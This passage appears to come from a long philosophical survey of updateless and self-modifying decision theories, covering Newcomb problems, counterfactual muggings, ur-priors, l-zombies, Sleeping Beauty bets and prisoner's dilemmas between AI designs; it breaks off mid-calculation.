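Another participant in the 2009 argument suggested that a CDT agent that rewrites itself becomes an agent with the best possible decision theory but slightly damaged preferences. It might prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 in Newcomb problems set before midnight on 15 October 2060, and have normal preferences after that. The participant regarded the line between a program's algorithm and its preferences as arbitrary, so the exception could be counted as part of either. If it is counted as a preference, Early and Late want different things, which would explain why they act differently.

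Yudkowsky rejected this. An agent that follows his timeless theory always acts to get a million dollars, which is an aim that can be stated in a few words. Stating the CDT agent's supposed preference requires describing the exact path by which the money arrives, including the agent's own decision algorithm. He thought it better to say that the CDT agent is losing. If it counts as winning by peculiar standards of its own, he argued, "preference" and "win" become loose enough to describe the ripples in a pond.

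Late's other choices support him. Suppose that at noon Omega offers to scan Late again, for a fee, and to refill the opaque box according to what it finds. This second scan was still in the future when Late filled in its table at 7:05, so the table has Late accept the offer and then take one box. The new scan raises Late's expected takings from $11,000 to $990,000, and Late would pay up to $979,000 for it. An agent that really preferred $1,000 would pay nothing. One could add that the preference lapses whenever a later scan is on offer, but each such addition builds another piece of causal reasoning into the agent's preferences.

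The participant stretched the word because human beings do not run a compact decision algorithm either, and anyone who wants to build a machine that serves human preferences has to work out what those preferences are. Yudkowsky replied that someone who treats people as perfect maximisers with crazy preferences will extract crazy preferences. The same warning applies to Late. Its behavior at the boxes is poor evidence of what it wants, because it wants the million as much as Early does.

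### Whose initial credences?

If Early and Late share the same aims, the accident must lie in the standard each uses to judge its policies. Meacham scores strategies by an agent's "initial credences", and offers more than one account of what these are. They could be the credences the agent actually had first, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, or the agent's ur-prior. The ur-prior is the set of credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, whether or not it ever held them.

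#### The agent's actual first credences

If the starting point is the agent's actual first credences, slow downloads and early news no longer matter once the agent exists. The engineer's timing still matters, and so does anything else that shaped the agent's opinions before it had formed any of its own.

Under the causal version of the rule, the accident of when an agent was born can still matter, as the date of rewriting did for Early and Late. Meacham points out that if a predictor makes her prediction before a causal agent is born, the agent takes both boxes even if it can bind itself. Suppose Omega reads two programs from a disk at 7:02, and an engineer switches one on at 7:00 and the other at 7:05. By causal reasoning, only the program already running at 7:02 can influence the reading. Different initial credences would not help the other program, because no credences let a strategy cause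 an earlier event. The evidential version of the rule avoids this problem.

An agent may also not know what it first believed. In that case, Meacham's second formula averages a strategy's scores over the sets of credences the agent might have started with, weighting each set by how likely the agent now thinks it is to be the original one.

Suppose an agent cannot tell whether the engineer loaded the witness's report before or after pressing the switch. If s is its present probability that it started without the report, a policy of paying scores

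s × $4,950 − (1 − s) × $49.50

This is positive when s is above 1/101. The agent therefore pays Omega even if it is 98% sure that it began by believing the coin had landed tails.

The result then depends on the agent's beliefs about its history, which can be wrong, rather than on the history itself. An agent that believed a forged start-up log could decide to keep its $100. The standard also changes whenever the agent learns something about its beginnings, so the agent at 7:00 and the agent at 9:00 can again disagree about what to do at noon, which is the kind of disagreement that plain CDT agents rewrote themselves to prevent.

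#### An ideal subject's first credences

Meacham credits the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb with suggesting that initial credences are those an ideal subject would have in the agent's situation. This would make the rule an "ideal observer" theory of self-interest. An agent whose designers gave it a foolish opinion would not have to act on that opinion, because an ideal subject would never have held it.

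The difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the agent's situation. If the witness's report was in memory when the engineer pressed the switch, an ideal subject in that position would also start with a credence of 1/200 in heads and refuse to pay. If the report doesn't count as part of the situation, the ideal subject starts at one half and pays. The suggestion removes errors in the agent's starting point, but the engineer's timing was not an error.

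Meacham adds that one might also replace the agent's initial utilities with the ideal subject's. That would remove accidents in what the agent first wanted, but it could leave the agent working for things it has never cared about.

#### The ur-prior

Meacham finds the ur-prior more attractive than the agent's actual first credences. Under the ur-prior, a witness's report counts as evidence no matter when the agent received it. Both of the engineer's agents therefore judge the policy by how probable heads was before any report came in, and both pay. An agent's upbringing, its designers' opinions and the moment it was switched on do not affect the calculation.

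The agent must then defer to credences that perhaps nobody has ever held. It must take seriously any possibility that has significant probability under those credences, including possibilities that everyone has since ruled out. And if different agents can have different ur-priors, what an agent should do again depends partly on accident.

Meacham mentions the disagreement on this point only in passing. Objective Bayesians hold that all agents have the same ur-prior, and subjective Bayesians hold that different agents can have different ones. (A Bayesian is someone who thinks that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and change with evidence in a set way.)

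The disagreement matters less for coins than for many other subjects. Many subjective Bayesians accept the Principal Principle, under which an agent that knows the chance of an event, and has no other information about how it turned out, must set its credence equal to that chance. Two agents who accept it may start with very different views on most subjects, but both will give heads a probability of one half given that the coin is fair, so both will pay Omega if nothing else is at stake.

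No-mega is harder because there is no known probability that an agent will meet a predictor that rewards refusers. Ray Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, is a well-known attempt to assign such probabilities. It halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that generates its predictions, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose the No-mega hypothesis takes two bits more than the Omega hypothesis in one language, and the two are equally long in another. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the policies have these values.

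| Language | Weight on No-mega | Value of a policy of paying Omega | Value of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-mega two bits longer | 1/5 | $3,960 | $2,000 |
| Equal lengths | 1/2 | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Two bits are enough to reverse the verdict, and there is no generally accepted argument that any one programming language is correct for this purpose. An objective Bayesian can reply that a correct ur-prior might exist even though no one can yet write it down. The agent would then have to act on its best estimate of that ur-prior. Meacham's averaging formula can express this if the agent averages over candidates for the correct ur-prior instead of over its possible first credences. But the agent has to divide its credence among the candidates, and two agents may do that differently too.

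An updateless agent keeps its weight of one half or one fifth even after it has met Omega, so learning more does not settle the matter. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* contrasts features like this with a mistaken belief about gravity, which we would expect an agent to correct as it becomes more capable in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies prior probabilities partly for that reason.

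Dai's original design suggests a way to accept more than one ur-prior. Under certain conditions, one can represent his agent's preferences over possible worlds as probabilities and a utility function. The probabilities then partly measure how much the agent cares about what happens in each world. Two agents with different priors can therefore agree on every fact while one cares more than the other about worlds that contain No-mega, and history shapes what agents care about anyway.

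This reading suits someone who thinks all possible worlds exist. It is harder for anyone else to accept, because it means the agent gives up real money for the sake of worlds it knows are unreal. Yudkowsky's complaint about stretching the word "preference" applies here too. When a gambler calls a coin fair, that sounds like a claim about the coin, and it would be strange to take it to mean that the gambler cares equally about heads-worlds and tails-worlds.

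If there were one correct ur-prior, it could settle more than a single agent's policy. Meacham sketches a global rule in which a strategy assigns a part to every possible agent, and each agent plays its own part in the strategy that scores best. He uses an objective ur-prior so that he doesn't have to pick an agent whose credences everyone else must follow. Q, R and S would all judge by the same credences, as would Hedden's duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Those credences would no longer depend on who created whom, or which duplicate was the original woman. The agents' aims could still differ, because each agent scores the strategies by its own utilities.

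### Whether dependence on history is a defect

In many ordinary cases, history affects what people should do or believe. A man who promised the driver $1,000 owes her money that a passer-by does not. A juror who heard the alibi should have different beliefs from one who slept through it. If these differences are unobjectionable, perhaps it is also unobjectionable for Early and Late to act differently.

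The two EDT successors had heard the same news by noon, but they disagreed because one heard it a minute before rewriting itself and the other a minute after. Evidence affects jurors differently. What a juror heard last week matters because the juror remembers it now. Two jurors who began with the same opinions and have since heard the same testimony should agree, and by the standard rule for revising probabilities, the order in which they heard it makes no difference.

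Promises come closer, because the date of a promise often matters and Early and Late did commit themselves to different things. Schwarz describes committing oneself to one-boxing as turning one's future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything on the basis of its own information and goals. If that is right, Early and Late do not choose anything at noon, and they differ only as two alarm clocks set for different times do. They made their rational choices at 7:00 and 7:05, when their situations differed because Omega had not yet scanned Early but had already scanned Late.

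This defence covers only agents that actually bound themselves. The engineer's two agents, which judge by their first beliefs, never promised anyone anything, and neither is an automaton. *Reframing* offers a better model for them by treating paying as cooperation with one's past self. People cooperate with particular partners. A woman who helps an old friend move house need not show that her friend is more deserving than a stranger's friend, and an agent might likewise be loyal to its own first self without claiming that this self had the best beliefs. But the agent's first self had never heard of Omega, so it could not have asked the agent to pay, as a friend can ask for help.

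Dependence on history can also hurt an agent. In another online argument, someone imagined rivals who commit to war with any descendant of a CDT agent that doesn't hand over 99% of its resources. Another participant replied that the rivals could make the same threat against the descendants of any other theory or designer. They could, but the threat would not work equally well on all of them. If the rivals bind themselves before the CDT agent rewrites itself, its successor treats their commitment as fixed and gives up the resources whenever war would leave it worse off. An agent that reasons from a point before the threat can refuse, as it did in Retro Blackmail, and rivals who foresee the refusal gain nothing by threatening it.

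A defender of CDT can accept these consequences and say that Late missed the scan, nothing it does at noon can change that, and so it may as well take the extra $1,000. One can reply that a slow download should not decide which act is rational, but then it is hard to explain why it should matter whether an engineer loaded a report before or after pressing a switch. Going back to the agent's first beliefs removes only the effect of the download. Removing the effect of the switch as well requires the ur-prior, and therefore an answer to whether all agents share the same one.

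## Cases an agent is born into, and reasons to pay that need no earlier commitment

An agent can keep a commitment it would have made earlier only if it would have wanted to make it at some earlier time. But a predictor may have studied the agent's design before the agent existed, and a coin may have landed so long ago that the agent has always known the result. If the agent has always known that it lost the coin toss, no past self would have chosen to pay, so any reason to pay has to come from something other than its past.

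### A prediction made before the agent's birth

When the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction before the agent is born, a CDT agent takes both boxes even if it can bind itself from its first moment. An EDT agent binds itself to take one box, because this commitment is as good a sign of a full box as it would be if the prediction came later.

Meacham uses this example in a dispute about whether being poor counts against a decision theory. Supporters of EDT ask why CDT agents, if they are so smart, do not end up rich. Defenders of CDT answer that EDT agents lose money too, when both boxes are transparent or when an infallible predictor tells them how their baseball bets will turn out. The Binding Principle, which philosophers used to defend standard decision theory, undermines this answer. An EDT agent that can bind itself early enough avoids both losses, but a CDT agent that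 can bind itself still loses the million when the prediction was made before its birth, so the complaint now applies only to CDT.

An EDT agent would suffer a similar loss if it came into existence already knowing what was in the boxes. It would take both, and the predictor, foreseeing this, would have left out the million. Meacham denies that this counts against EDT in the same way. The complaint applies to an agent that expects one-boxers to end up richer and takes two boxes anyway, but an agent born knowing that the box is empty never expected one-boxing to make it rich. One could instead judge the agent by the predictor's objective chance of success. Meacham argues that the agent then either doesn't know the chances and is merely ignorant, or knows them and has initial credences that fail to match them.

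This shows that EDT is not inconsistent, but the agent still gets only $1,000. Deferring to its first beliefs would not help, because those beliefs already rule out the million.

### A sky that was always blue

An old coin toss poses no problem as long as the agent starts out ignorant of the result. In 2010 Fallenstein described a case in which nobody has ever been ignorant of it. Omega says it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. It now asks for payment, as in an ordinary counterfactual mugging. The person it asks has seen a blue sky all their life, as has every other human.

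Fallenstein argued that this person should not pay. On this view, the only good reason to pay Omega is that an agent expecting such an offer would rewrite itself to accept. Here nobody ever had that incentive, because everyone has always known enough to see that paying would gain nothing. One's parents and more distant human ancestors also saw a blue sky, so deferring to them makes no difference.

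Fallenstein was replying to Wei Dai's *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010). The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly every planet from producing a civilization that spreads through space. Nick Bostrom had written that he hoped Mars was sterile, because signs of life there would suggest that the filter lies ahead of humanity.

Dai begins with a case in which the agent has an earlier self. Omega will apply a filter to humanity, either one minute from now or in five years, by tossing a fair coin and wiping everyone out if it lands heads. Your future self chooses the date one day before the five years are up, and Omega acts now on its prediction of that choice. You would want your future self to choose the later date, which gives everyone five more years with probability one half.

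In Dai's other case, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a button today, and tossed a coin. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, if it had predicted that you would press the button, it set the device to destroy Earth right after you press it. Otherwise, it set the device to destroy Earth immediately. You are now looking at the button.

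Before the coin toss, Earth has an even chance of surviving whether or not you press, but if the coin lands heads, being disposed to press gives it an extra million years. You can see, however, that Earth was not destroyed a million years ago. If you are someone who won't press, and Omega predicted this correctly, the coin must have landed tails and Earth is safe. If you press, there is an even chance that you set off the device. An agent that updates on its own existence therefore does not press the button, whether it follows CDT or EDT.

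Dai held that the two cases have the same structure and that you should press the button. Fallenstein's 2010 argument supports not pressing it, because no human was ever in a position to want it pressed.

Dai also concluded that a late filter is not bad news. Hanson replied that people who already know they have passed every earlier filter will find it discouraging that the biggest ones lie ahead, and that what he might have wanted to commit to before the universe began was not very relevant. Another reader pointed out that one can prefer a late toss to an early one and still prefer an early toss known to have come up tails to a late toss that might come up either way. Dai then conceded that he did not know why people call anything good or bad news, so he might be wrong about that part. The concession does not affect his argument for pressing the button, which is about what to do, not how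 to feel about what one learns.

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny agrees with Fallenstein's early view of self-modification. The paper compares self-modification with three other reasons an agent might have to pay, none of which requires an earlier self: it might doubt what it can infer from its own existence, suspect that it is inside Omega's simulation, or care about what happens in the other branch.

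### Minds that nobody ever runs

In 2014 Fallenstein gave up the 2010 position, partly because of the idea of an l-zombie, or "logical philosophical zombie". An l-zombie is a human being who could have existed but doesn't. More exactly, it is a program that would compute that person's thoughts if anybody ran it, but nobody ever does, so no one has the experiences. If somebody did run it, those thoughts would include "I am conscious, so I exist".

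If only a tiny fraction of possible people ever exist, someone who refused to infer anything from their own experience would have to conclude that they were almost certainly an l-zombie. Fallenstein thought it reasonable for people to infer from their experience that they exist. Everyone who actually makes this inference is right. The l-zombies are all wrong, but what they would decide normally has no effect on the world.

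It can have an effect when Omega makes predictions. In Fallenstein's example, a coin has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. Omega says it landed heads and offers either to create an AI that would be good for humanity or to destroy humanity. Omega predicted this choice before the toss. On tails, it would have created the AI if it had predicted "destroy", and destroyed humanity if it had predicted "create". A disposition to choose "destroy" therefore saves humanity with probability 999/1,000, and a disposition to choose "create" saves it with probability 1/1,000.

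If the coin had landed tails, the person who hears that it landed heads would have been an l-zombie. Omega would still have worked out that person's choice, without running the program, and acted on it. If the l-zombie wrongly believed that it existed and that the coin had therefore landed heads, its choice could doom real people. Fallenstein concluded that the right choice is "destroy", because the same mathematical process makes the decision in both worlds and has no evidence about which one is actual. The same applies to the people who grew up under a blue sky. If the sky had turned green, they would be l-zombies, but Omega could still have predicted whether they would pay.

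Fallenstein recommended choosing "destroy" and being deeply sad about it, not cheerful. If the coin landed heads, a conscious person would be feeling cheerful while humanity was about to die, and if it landed tails, nobody would be there to feel cheerful. Fallenstein took the same view of the Great Filter, and thought Dai was right about which filter to choose but wrong to say that a late one should not worry us.

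This argument applies to cases an agent is born into, because it depends on what the agent's decision procedure would output, not on anything the agent once believed. It gives a CDT agent no reason to pay, since a program that nobody runs causes nothing, and Omega made its prediction long before the agent chooses. It also requires the agent to identify with an abstract computation. Someone who is certain of being conscious can reply that no l-zombie is wondering what to do, and that the policy prevents a disaster only in a world that isn't real.

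Fallenstein admitted to still being confused about the idea and thought that l-zombies probably do not exist, because physics suggests the universe is large enough to contain every physically possible human brain. Fallenstein's post *SUDT*, which sets out a simplified updateless theory, says the argument works without them. Even if every possible person exists, some might exist in far greater numbers than others, and an agent's reasoning would then still affect worlds where people like it are rare.

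#### A button that seems to save the world

Fallenstein's other reason for changing sides was that updating can go badly wrong when an agent influences whether it exists, or whether it is there to make the choice. In Fallenstein's example, Omega kidnaps you in 2014, wakes you in 2100, and hands you a button that costs $50 to press. (In the original story, the button leads to torture, a detail Fallenstein later regretted as needless.) Omega explains that you get the button only if either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press it, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't.

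Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time and the two fates were equally likely. Given that you have the button, the probability that humanity flourished is 99% conditional on your pressing it and 1% conditional on your not pressing it. An agent that updates on having the button and reasons evidentially will press it, because it considers $50 a very small price for the survival of the species.

But humanity's fate doesn't depend on the button. Before the agent wakes, there is an even chance that humanity flourished and an even chance that the agent will receive the button, whichever policy the agent follows. A policy of pressing costs $25 on average and achieves nothing, so an updateless agent does not press.

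Fallenstein tried to save updating by treating it as indifference to worlds in which the agent doesn't consciously make the choice, giving them all a utility of zero. The agent still pressed the button. The repair also made decisions depend on where zero falls on the utility scale, although its position ordinarily has no meaning. For example, an agent that could decide whether Omega would create it would say yes only if the resulting world had a utility above zero. Fallenstein found no satisfactory way to update in such problems and concluded that agents should not try.

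That claim is too strong if it includes followers of CDT. They can update on having the button and still not press it, because pressing it has no effect on what happened to humanity. The case is a problem for combining updating with evidential reasoning.

#### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The same combination causes trouble in anthropic problems, in which an agent draws conclusions from the fact that it exists or is making a certain observation. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. If the coin lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember Monday.

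*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) describes a pair of bets that exploits her. For example, a bet on Sunday wins her $17 on heads and loses her $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

| Coin | Sunday bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$17 | −$19 | −$2 |
| Tails | −$14 | 2 × $6 = +$12 | −$2 |

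The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, suppose she follows the self-indication assumption, which weights each world by how often someone in it makes her current observation. Tails then has a probability of 2/3. If she also follows EDT, she treats taking the bet as evidence that she takes it on any other awakening too, so its value is 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. She takes this bet too, and together the two bets lose her $2 however the coin landed.

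Neither half of the combination would have led her to take the bet. If she followed EDT but kept tails at one half, the waking bet would be worth −$3.50. If she followed CDT and used 2/3, it would be worth about −$2.33, because her choice would not influence the other awakening. (CDT has its own losing bets when combined with a rival rule for anthropic probabilities.)

Troubles like these lead some people to give up anthropic updating. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, bypasses the probabilities and looks directly for the correct decision, which depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards one another. Stastny thinks this is where the case for being updateless gets most of its force. An agent that never treats its existence as evidence needs no past self to defer to, so this approach also covers the blue sky and doomsday device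 cases. It gives a causal agent less reason to pay, since that agent still sees no way to affect a prediction made before it was born.

DiGiovanni defends updating. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet. She sees that the two bets together guarantee a loss, so she commits to taking only the first. If she can't commit, then on waking she thinks tails is likely enough to make the second bet worthwhile. The loss is certain only from her point of view on Sunday, which she no longer holds. DiGiovanni likewise holds that an agent born into a counterfactual mugging should refuse to pay, because the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist.

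DiGiovanni answers the objection that an agent should not have beliefs it will commit to disregarding by arguing that EDT only tells an agent to choose the best act available. A commitment removes some acts, so keeping it is consistent with the updated beliefs. DiGiovanni also doubts that giving up anthropic updating would remove the problem. Even an agent that rules out only the worlds where nobody makes its observation can be guaranteed to lose money if agents with different evidence make the same choices.

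The method is also open to objection, because the bets exploit Beauty only if she follows EDT and cares about her other awakenings as much as her present one. Someone unsure about EDT would have to adjust their estimate of how the coin landed according to how plausible they found a theory of choice, and DiGiovanni can think of no other subject in which beliefs should work like that. The dependence on selfishness that Armstrong found supports the same objection, if one thinks that how much Beauty cares about Tuesday is irrelevant to how the coin landed.

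DiGiovanni allows that someone may take it as a basic principle that decisions should be best by some prior, and does not claim to refute them. A drawback of this defence is that, by the same reasoning, an EDT agent that wakes in 2100 without having bound itself seems obliged to press Fallenstein's button.

### Being inside Omega's simulation

Fallenstein's l-zombies matter only if Omega can predict people without running them. If Omega predicts by simulation, an agent has a simpler reason to pay. In a counterfactual mugging, Omega might have to tell a simulated agent that the coin landed tails in order to find out how it would respond, whatever the real coin did. Let s be the agent's probability that it is the simulated one. If it is, the real coin still has an even chance of landing heads, and paying in the simulation then causes Omega to hand over $10,000 in reality. If it isn't, paying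 loses $100. Paying is therefore better when

s × 0.5 × $10,000 > (1 − s) × $100

which holds once s exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

Stastny notes that this reasoning works for orthodox CDT agents and for agents born into the problem. It doesn't require an earlier self, because the effects of the agent's payment are still in the future. The agent must care about money that the real agent collects, as the simulated agents in Newcomb's problem had to, but it doesn't have to value money in worlds it thinks are unreal.

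The assumptions are demanding, though. If the real coin landed heads and Omega tells a simulated agent that it landed tails, Omega has said something false. Nesov's Omega is entirely honest, so an agent that trusts Omega completely can conclude that it is not in such a simulation.

Simulating a large and complicated agent also takes a lot of computation. Omega might reduce this by using a rougher copy, but the copy might choose differently, and the agent would have to account for that when deciding what its own choice would accomplish. In the blue sky case, the copy would need a lifetime's memories of a sky that never existed.

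Stastny adds that Omega could predict an agent that wants paperclips by running a copy that reasons in the same way but wants staplers. A CDT agent that knows this can tell from its wish for paperclips that it is the real one, and then has no reason to pay. Finally, an agent that asks how likely it is to be the copy is again reasoning from its own existence, which risks the same sure losses as in Beauty's bets.

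### Caring about what happens in the other branch

An agent may accept that it isn't simulated, update on everything it knows, and still pay, if it cares about what happens where the coin landed heads. Let e be its credence that a world like that exists, and let w be the value it gives to a dollar there compared with a dollar here. If it treats paying as near-conclusive evidence of what Omega predicted in the other world, it should pay when

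e × w × $10,000 > $100

so e × w must exceed 1%. An agent that gives the other world a one in ten chance of existing, and cares half as much about money there, still pays.

According to Stastny, this gives EDT agents and followers of the timeless theory a reason to pay without any self-modification. It gives orthodox CDT agents no such reason, because nothing an agent does in one world affects the other. The reason can also apply to agents born into the problem, if they give enough credence to a world in which they were born into the other branch. The person under the blue sky would have to think it likely enough that the sky did turn green somewhere, and care about the people there.

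Nesov ruled out the easiest way of meeting this condition by making the coin deterministic, so there is no second quantum branch. The agent can still suppose that the universe is large enough for the other outcome to have happened elsewhere. Otherwise it must value events in a world it believes doesn't exist. One participant in an early discussion said that he did not care what happened in any possible world except his own. Someone replied that he would not want his future self to share that attitude, because it might lead him to refuse Omega. This gives him a reason to change his future preferences, but gives none to someone who already knows the coin landed tails and has never cared about the alternative.

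An agent with partial concern for the other branch can also act differently from a fully updateless one. Dai considered a mugging in which Omega asks for $100 and offers $101. A policy of paying is worth 50 cents on average, so an updateless agent with no other problem in view would pay. An agent that cares about the other branch pays only if e × w is above 100/101, or about 99%, so even slight doubt or partiality makes it refuse. Dai thought a person's values might have an impartial part that stays the same whatever they observe, and a self-regarding part that changes with what they observe. People do seem to care especially about the self they find themselves to be, and he saw how to handle this as a large open problem.

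A symmetrical version of the game seems to show that indifference to the other branch is a mistake. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. One reader called this the most persuasive argument for paying they had seen.

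It proves less than that, because here the agent that hands over the $100 also gets the money. An EDT agent that doesn't care about other worlds could still pay on tails, since paying is good evidence that it would have paid on heads, which would earn it $10,000 in its own world. In an ordinary mugging only a possible self gains, as Demski stresses in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, and the symmetrical game gives the agent no reason to care about that self.

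#### Nesov's account in terms of values

Nesov came to think that concern for other outcomes was the central issue. In a later discussion of successors, he separated two tasks that an updateless theory combines. The first is to coordinate what an agent does in different circumstances. The second is to keep the agent caring about a possible outcome even after an observation contradicts it. He thought the updateless approach was the wrong way to coordinate, because unrelated agents can cooperate without following a shared policy, and that it obscured what the second task involved.

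He described that other task as preserving values. Before the toss, an agent cares what happens on both heads and tails. Once it updates on tails, it acts as if it no longer cared what happens on heads, as it might if its utility function had changed. An agent that foresees this change can rewrite itself to prevent it, which is why son of CDT takes one box when the prediction comes after the rewrite.

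But self-modification preserves the agent's concern only for outcomes that were still open when it rewrote itself. Nesov considers the successor's values still wrong because they ignore all other possibilities. An agent born under a blue sky never had the chance to preserve a concern for the green-sky possibility. Its values have to cover such possibilities from the start, so one must specify those values before asking how to preserve them.

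Another participant asked why anyone who trusts an agent's decisions should distrust its decision to become its own successor. On that view, nothing is left to repair. Nesov has to answer that the original agent already valued the wrong things, which is hard to show without an independent account of what it should value.

Nesov wanted values that an agent could apply in any situation, including worlds with unfamiliar physical laws and worlds whose laws the agent doesn't know. He also wanted those values to keep the agent caring about all the situations it is not in. He thought each requirement fairly easy to meet alone, but said he was utterly confused about how to meet both.

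## Agents that were already alike before the change

Omega and the driver only respond to what the agent will do, but other agents make their own choices, and they may choose as the agent does without having examined it. This can happen because two programs are copies of one original, or because two designers who never met followed the same argument to the same conclusion. Son of CDT's 7:00 cutoff matters here too, because these similarities often predate the rewrite.

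### The prisoner's dilemma

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are the ones Wei Dai used in 2009, expressed in dollars.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $5 each | Agent $0, other $6 |
| Agent defects | Agent $6, other $0 | $1 each |

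Defecting always earns the agent $1 more, so two CDT agents both defect and get $1 each instead of $5.

An EDT agent's choice may give it evidence about the other player's. Let r be the amount by which cooperating, rather than defecting, raises the agent's probability that the other player cooperates. The other player's cooperation is worth $5 to the agent in either row, so the agent should cooperate when r × $5 exceeds $1, that is, when r is above 20%. The value of r is close to 100% against an exact copy and may be close to zero against a stranger.

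Suppose an engineer copies a CDT program at 6:00 and sends the copy to a distant computer. Both programs rewrite themselves at 7:00 and will play each other at noon, and neither can see what the other writes. Each is almost certain that the other will write the same entry. But neither can cause a change in p, the probability that the other writes "cooperate". Cooperating is therefore worth p × $5 and defecting is worth p × $5 + $1, so both write "defect" and get $1 each. Two EDT programs would write "cooperate" and get $5 each.

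If the engineer makes the copy at 8:00 instead, both players inherit the table that one program wrote at 7:00. A "cooperate" entry then causes both of them to cooperate, so the CDT program writes one. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a larger game of this kind. Each of 20 players either gives $2 to every other player or takes $5, so everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Omega announces in the morning that it will copy one agent that night to supply the other 19 players. A CDT agent that doesn't care how much money its copies get will use the day to commit itself to cooperating, because it can't influence the copies once Omega has made them. More generally, according to a comment on *Can you control the past*, son of CDT continues to neglect correlations that existed before it modified itself.

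Son of CDT can also cooperate with an unrelated program that reads its code after the change. Suppose the partner reads the table at 8:00 and cooperates if and only if it finds that the successor will cooperate with it. The successor then earns $5 if its table says "cooperate" and $1 if it says "defect", so the CDT agent has a causal reason to write "cooperate" at 7:00. If the partner relies on the agent's code from 6:59, or would cooperate with anyone, the CDT agent writes "defect".

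A partner might also guess what the successor will do from how similar programs usually behave, without reading any code. Yudkowsky pointed out that a CDT agent would treat such a guess like the 6:59 predictions, even if the partner makes it at noon, because the guess depends on conditions that existed before the rewrite.

### Whether a defector would become a cooperator

Yudkowsky suggested in 2009 that agents with many different starting points would probably converge on his timeless decision theory if they could rewrite themselves. He expected two followers of that theory to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each knew how the other reasoned. Dai doubted an agent that began as a defector would ever join them.

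Dai again assumed that agents cannot check one another's code. Suppose a defector expects to meet a timeless agent later. The timeless agent cannot tell whether the defector has changed, so it has to treat the defector the same way in either case. Changing therefore wins the defector no extra cooperation, but might lead it to cooperate where it would otherwise have defected, at a cost of $1.

Yudkowsky answered that Dai was presuming the answer by holding the other player's choice constant, as a two-boxer does with the contents of the boxes. If the timeless agent knows or can guess the defector's code, its choice depends on what the defector decides to become. Dai replied that this was already timeless reasoning, which the defector had not yet adopted. He also asked what evidence two AIs from different planets could have of each other's code if each could fake such evidence almost perfectly.

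Yudkowsky thought that whenever Dai argued that other agents would defect, Dai was guessing their code. Someone who saw three dealings between alien civilizations end in mutual cooperation would expect the next to end the same way, even though the civilizations had no physical connection. Programs in separate galaxies that factorise 123,456 get the same answer, and programs that work out how to treat strangers may also get the same answer as each other. Yudkowsky accepted that if agents reasoned in unrelated ways, a timeless agent would defect too.

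The two hardly disagreed about son of CDT. Yudkowsky had already said that a pure CDT agent would become one that cooperates only with those who saw its code after the change. His reply explains how agents that already take such connections into account can cooperate without proof, but it gives a CDT agent no causal reason to become one of them. He added that humans are not pure CDT agents, since they feel some impulse to take one box when the stakes are high enough. So if designers converge on the timeless theory, it will be because they never fully accepted CDT.

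Dai also conjectured that a CDT agent would not become fully timeless as long as it thought it might meet even one agent that could not know or guess its code. As the probability of such a meeting approached zero, the successor would approach a timeless agent. The conjecture needs a further condition, because son of CDT would still keep its exception if other agents knew its code only as it stood before 7:00.

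### Defectors among cooperators

Dai also worried that defectors would prosper wherever others cooperated. He imagined a designer with a brain lesion that makes him build a defecting AI without realising it, while everyone else builds cooperators. His AI would take everyone else's money. One participant answered that the designer was lucky, and that nobody could copy him by getting a lesion on purpose, because that would amount to choosing to defect. Yudkowsky added that this luck would last only while such lesions were rare and unpredictable. If designers often built defectors, timeless AIs would expect this and defect too.

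Dai later devised a game without this kind of luck. Omega enters two timeless AIs that cannot modify themselves, and a designer submits a third AI. Omega's AIs read the third one's code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, without telling either one which AI it faces.

Suppose the designer submits an AI that always defects. If one of Omega's AIs is playing, it has an even chance of facing the other, which will make the same choice. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $0 = $2.50 if it cooperates and $1 if it defects. Omega's AIs therefore cooperate, and the designer's AI gets $6 if it plays. A timeless AI would have got $5, so it seems that even a designer who accepts the timeless theory should submit a defector.

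Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Omega's AIs instead resolved to defect whenever the designer submitted a defector. The defector would then get only $1, so the designer would do better to submit a timeless AI. The result depends on which side can fix its policy first and leave the other to adapt. Yudkowsky considered this an open problem for his theory.

#### Species that build different agents

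Dai modeled the disagreement with a universe where nobody can physically prove what code an AI runs. In some species, everyone finds Yudkowsky's reasoning obvious and builds timeless AIs, while in others everyone finds Dai's obvious and builds AIs that act like timeless ones but always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In species like humanity, people disagree, and some designers are undecided or would rather settle the question by a formal method.

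Dai argued that an undecided designer's choice could be correlated only with those of timeless AIs and other undecided designers. If undecided designers are rare, they should build defectors, because their decision will hardly affect how often timeless AIs cooperate.

Some figures make this clearer. Suppose AIs meet at random and play for the payoffs above, and that 40% of them come from species that find cooperation obvious. That is enough for timeless AIs to go on cooperating. Let d be the share that undecided designers build, and suppose these designers all decide alike. One of their AIs can then expect:

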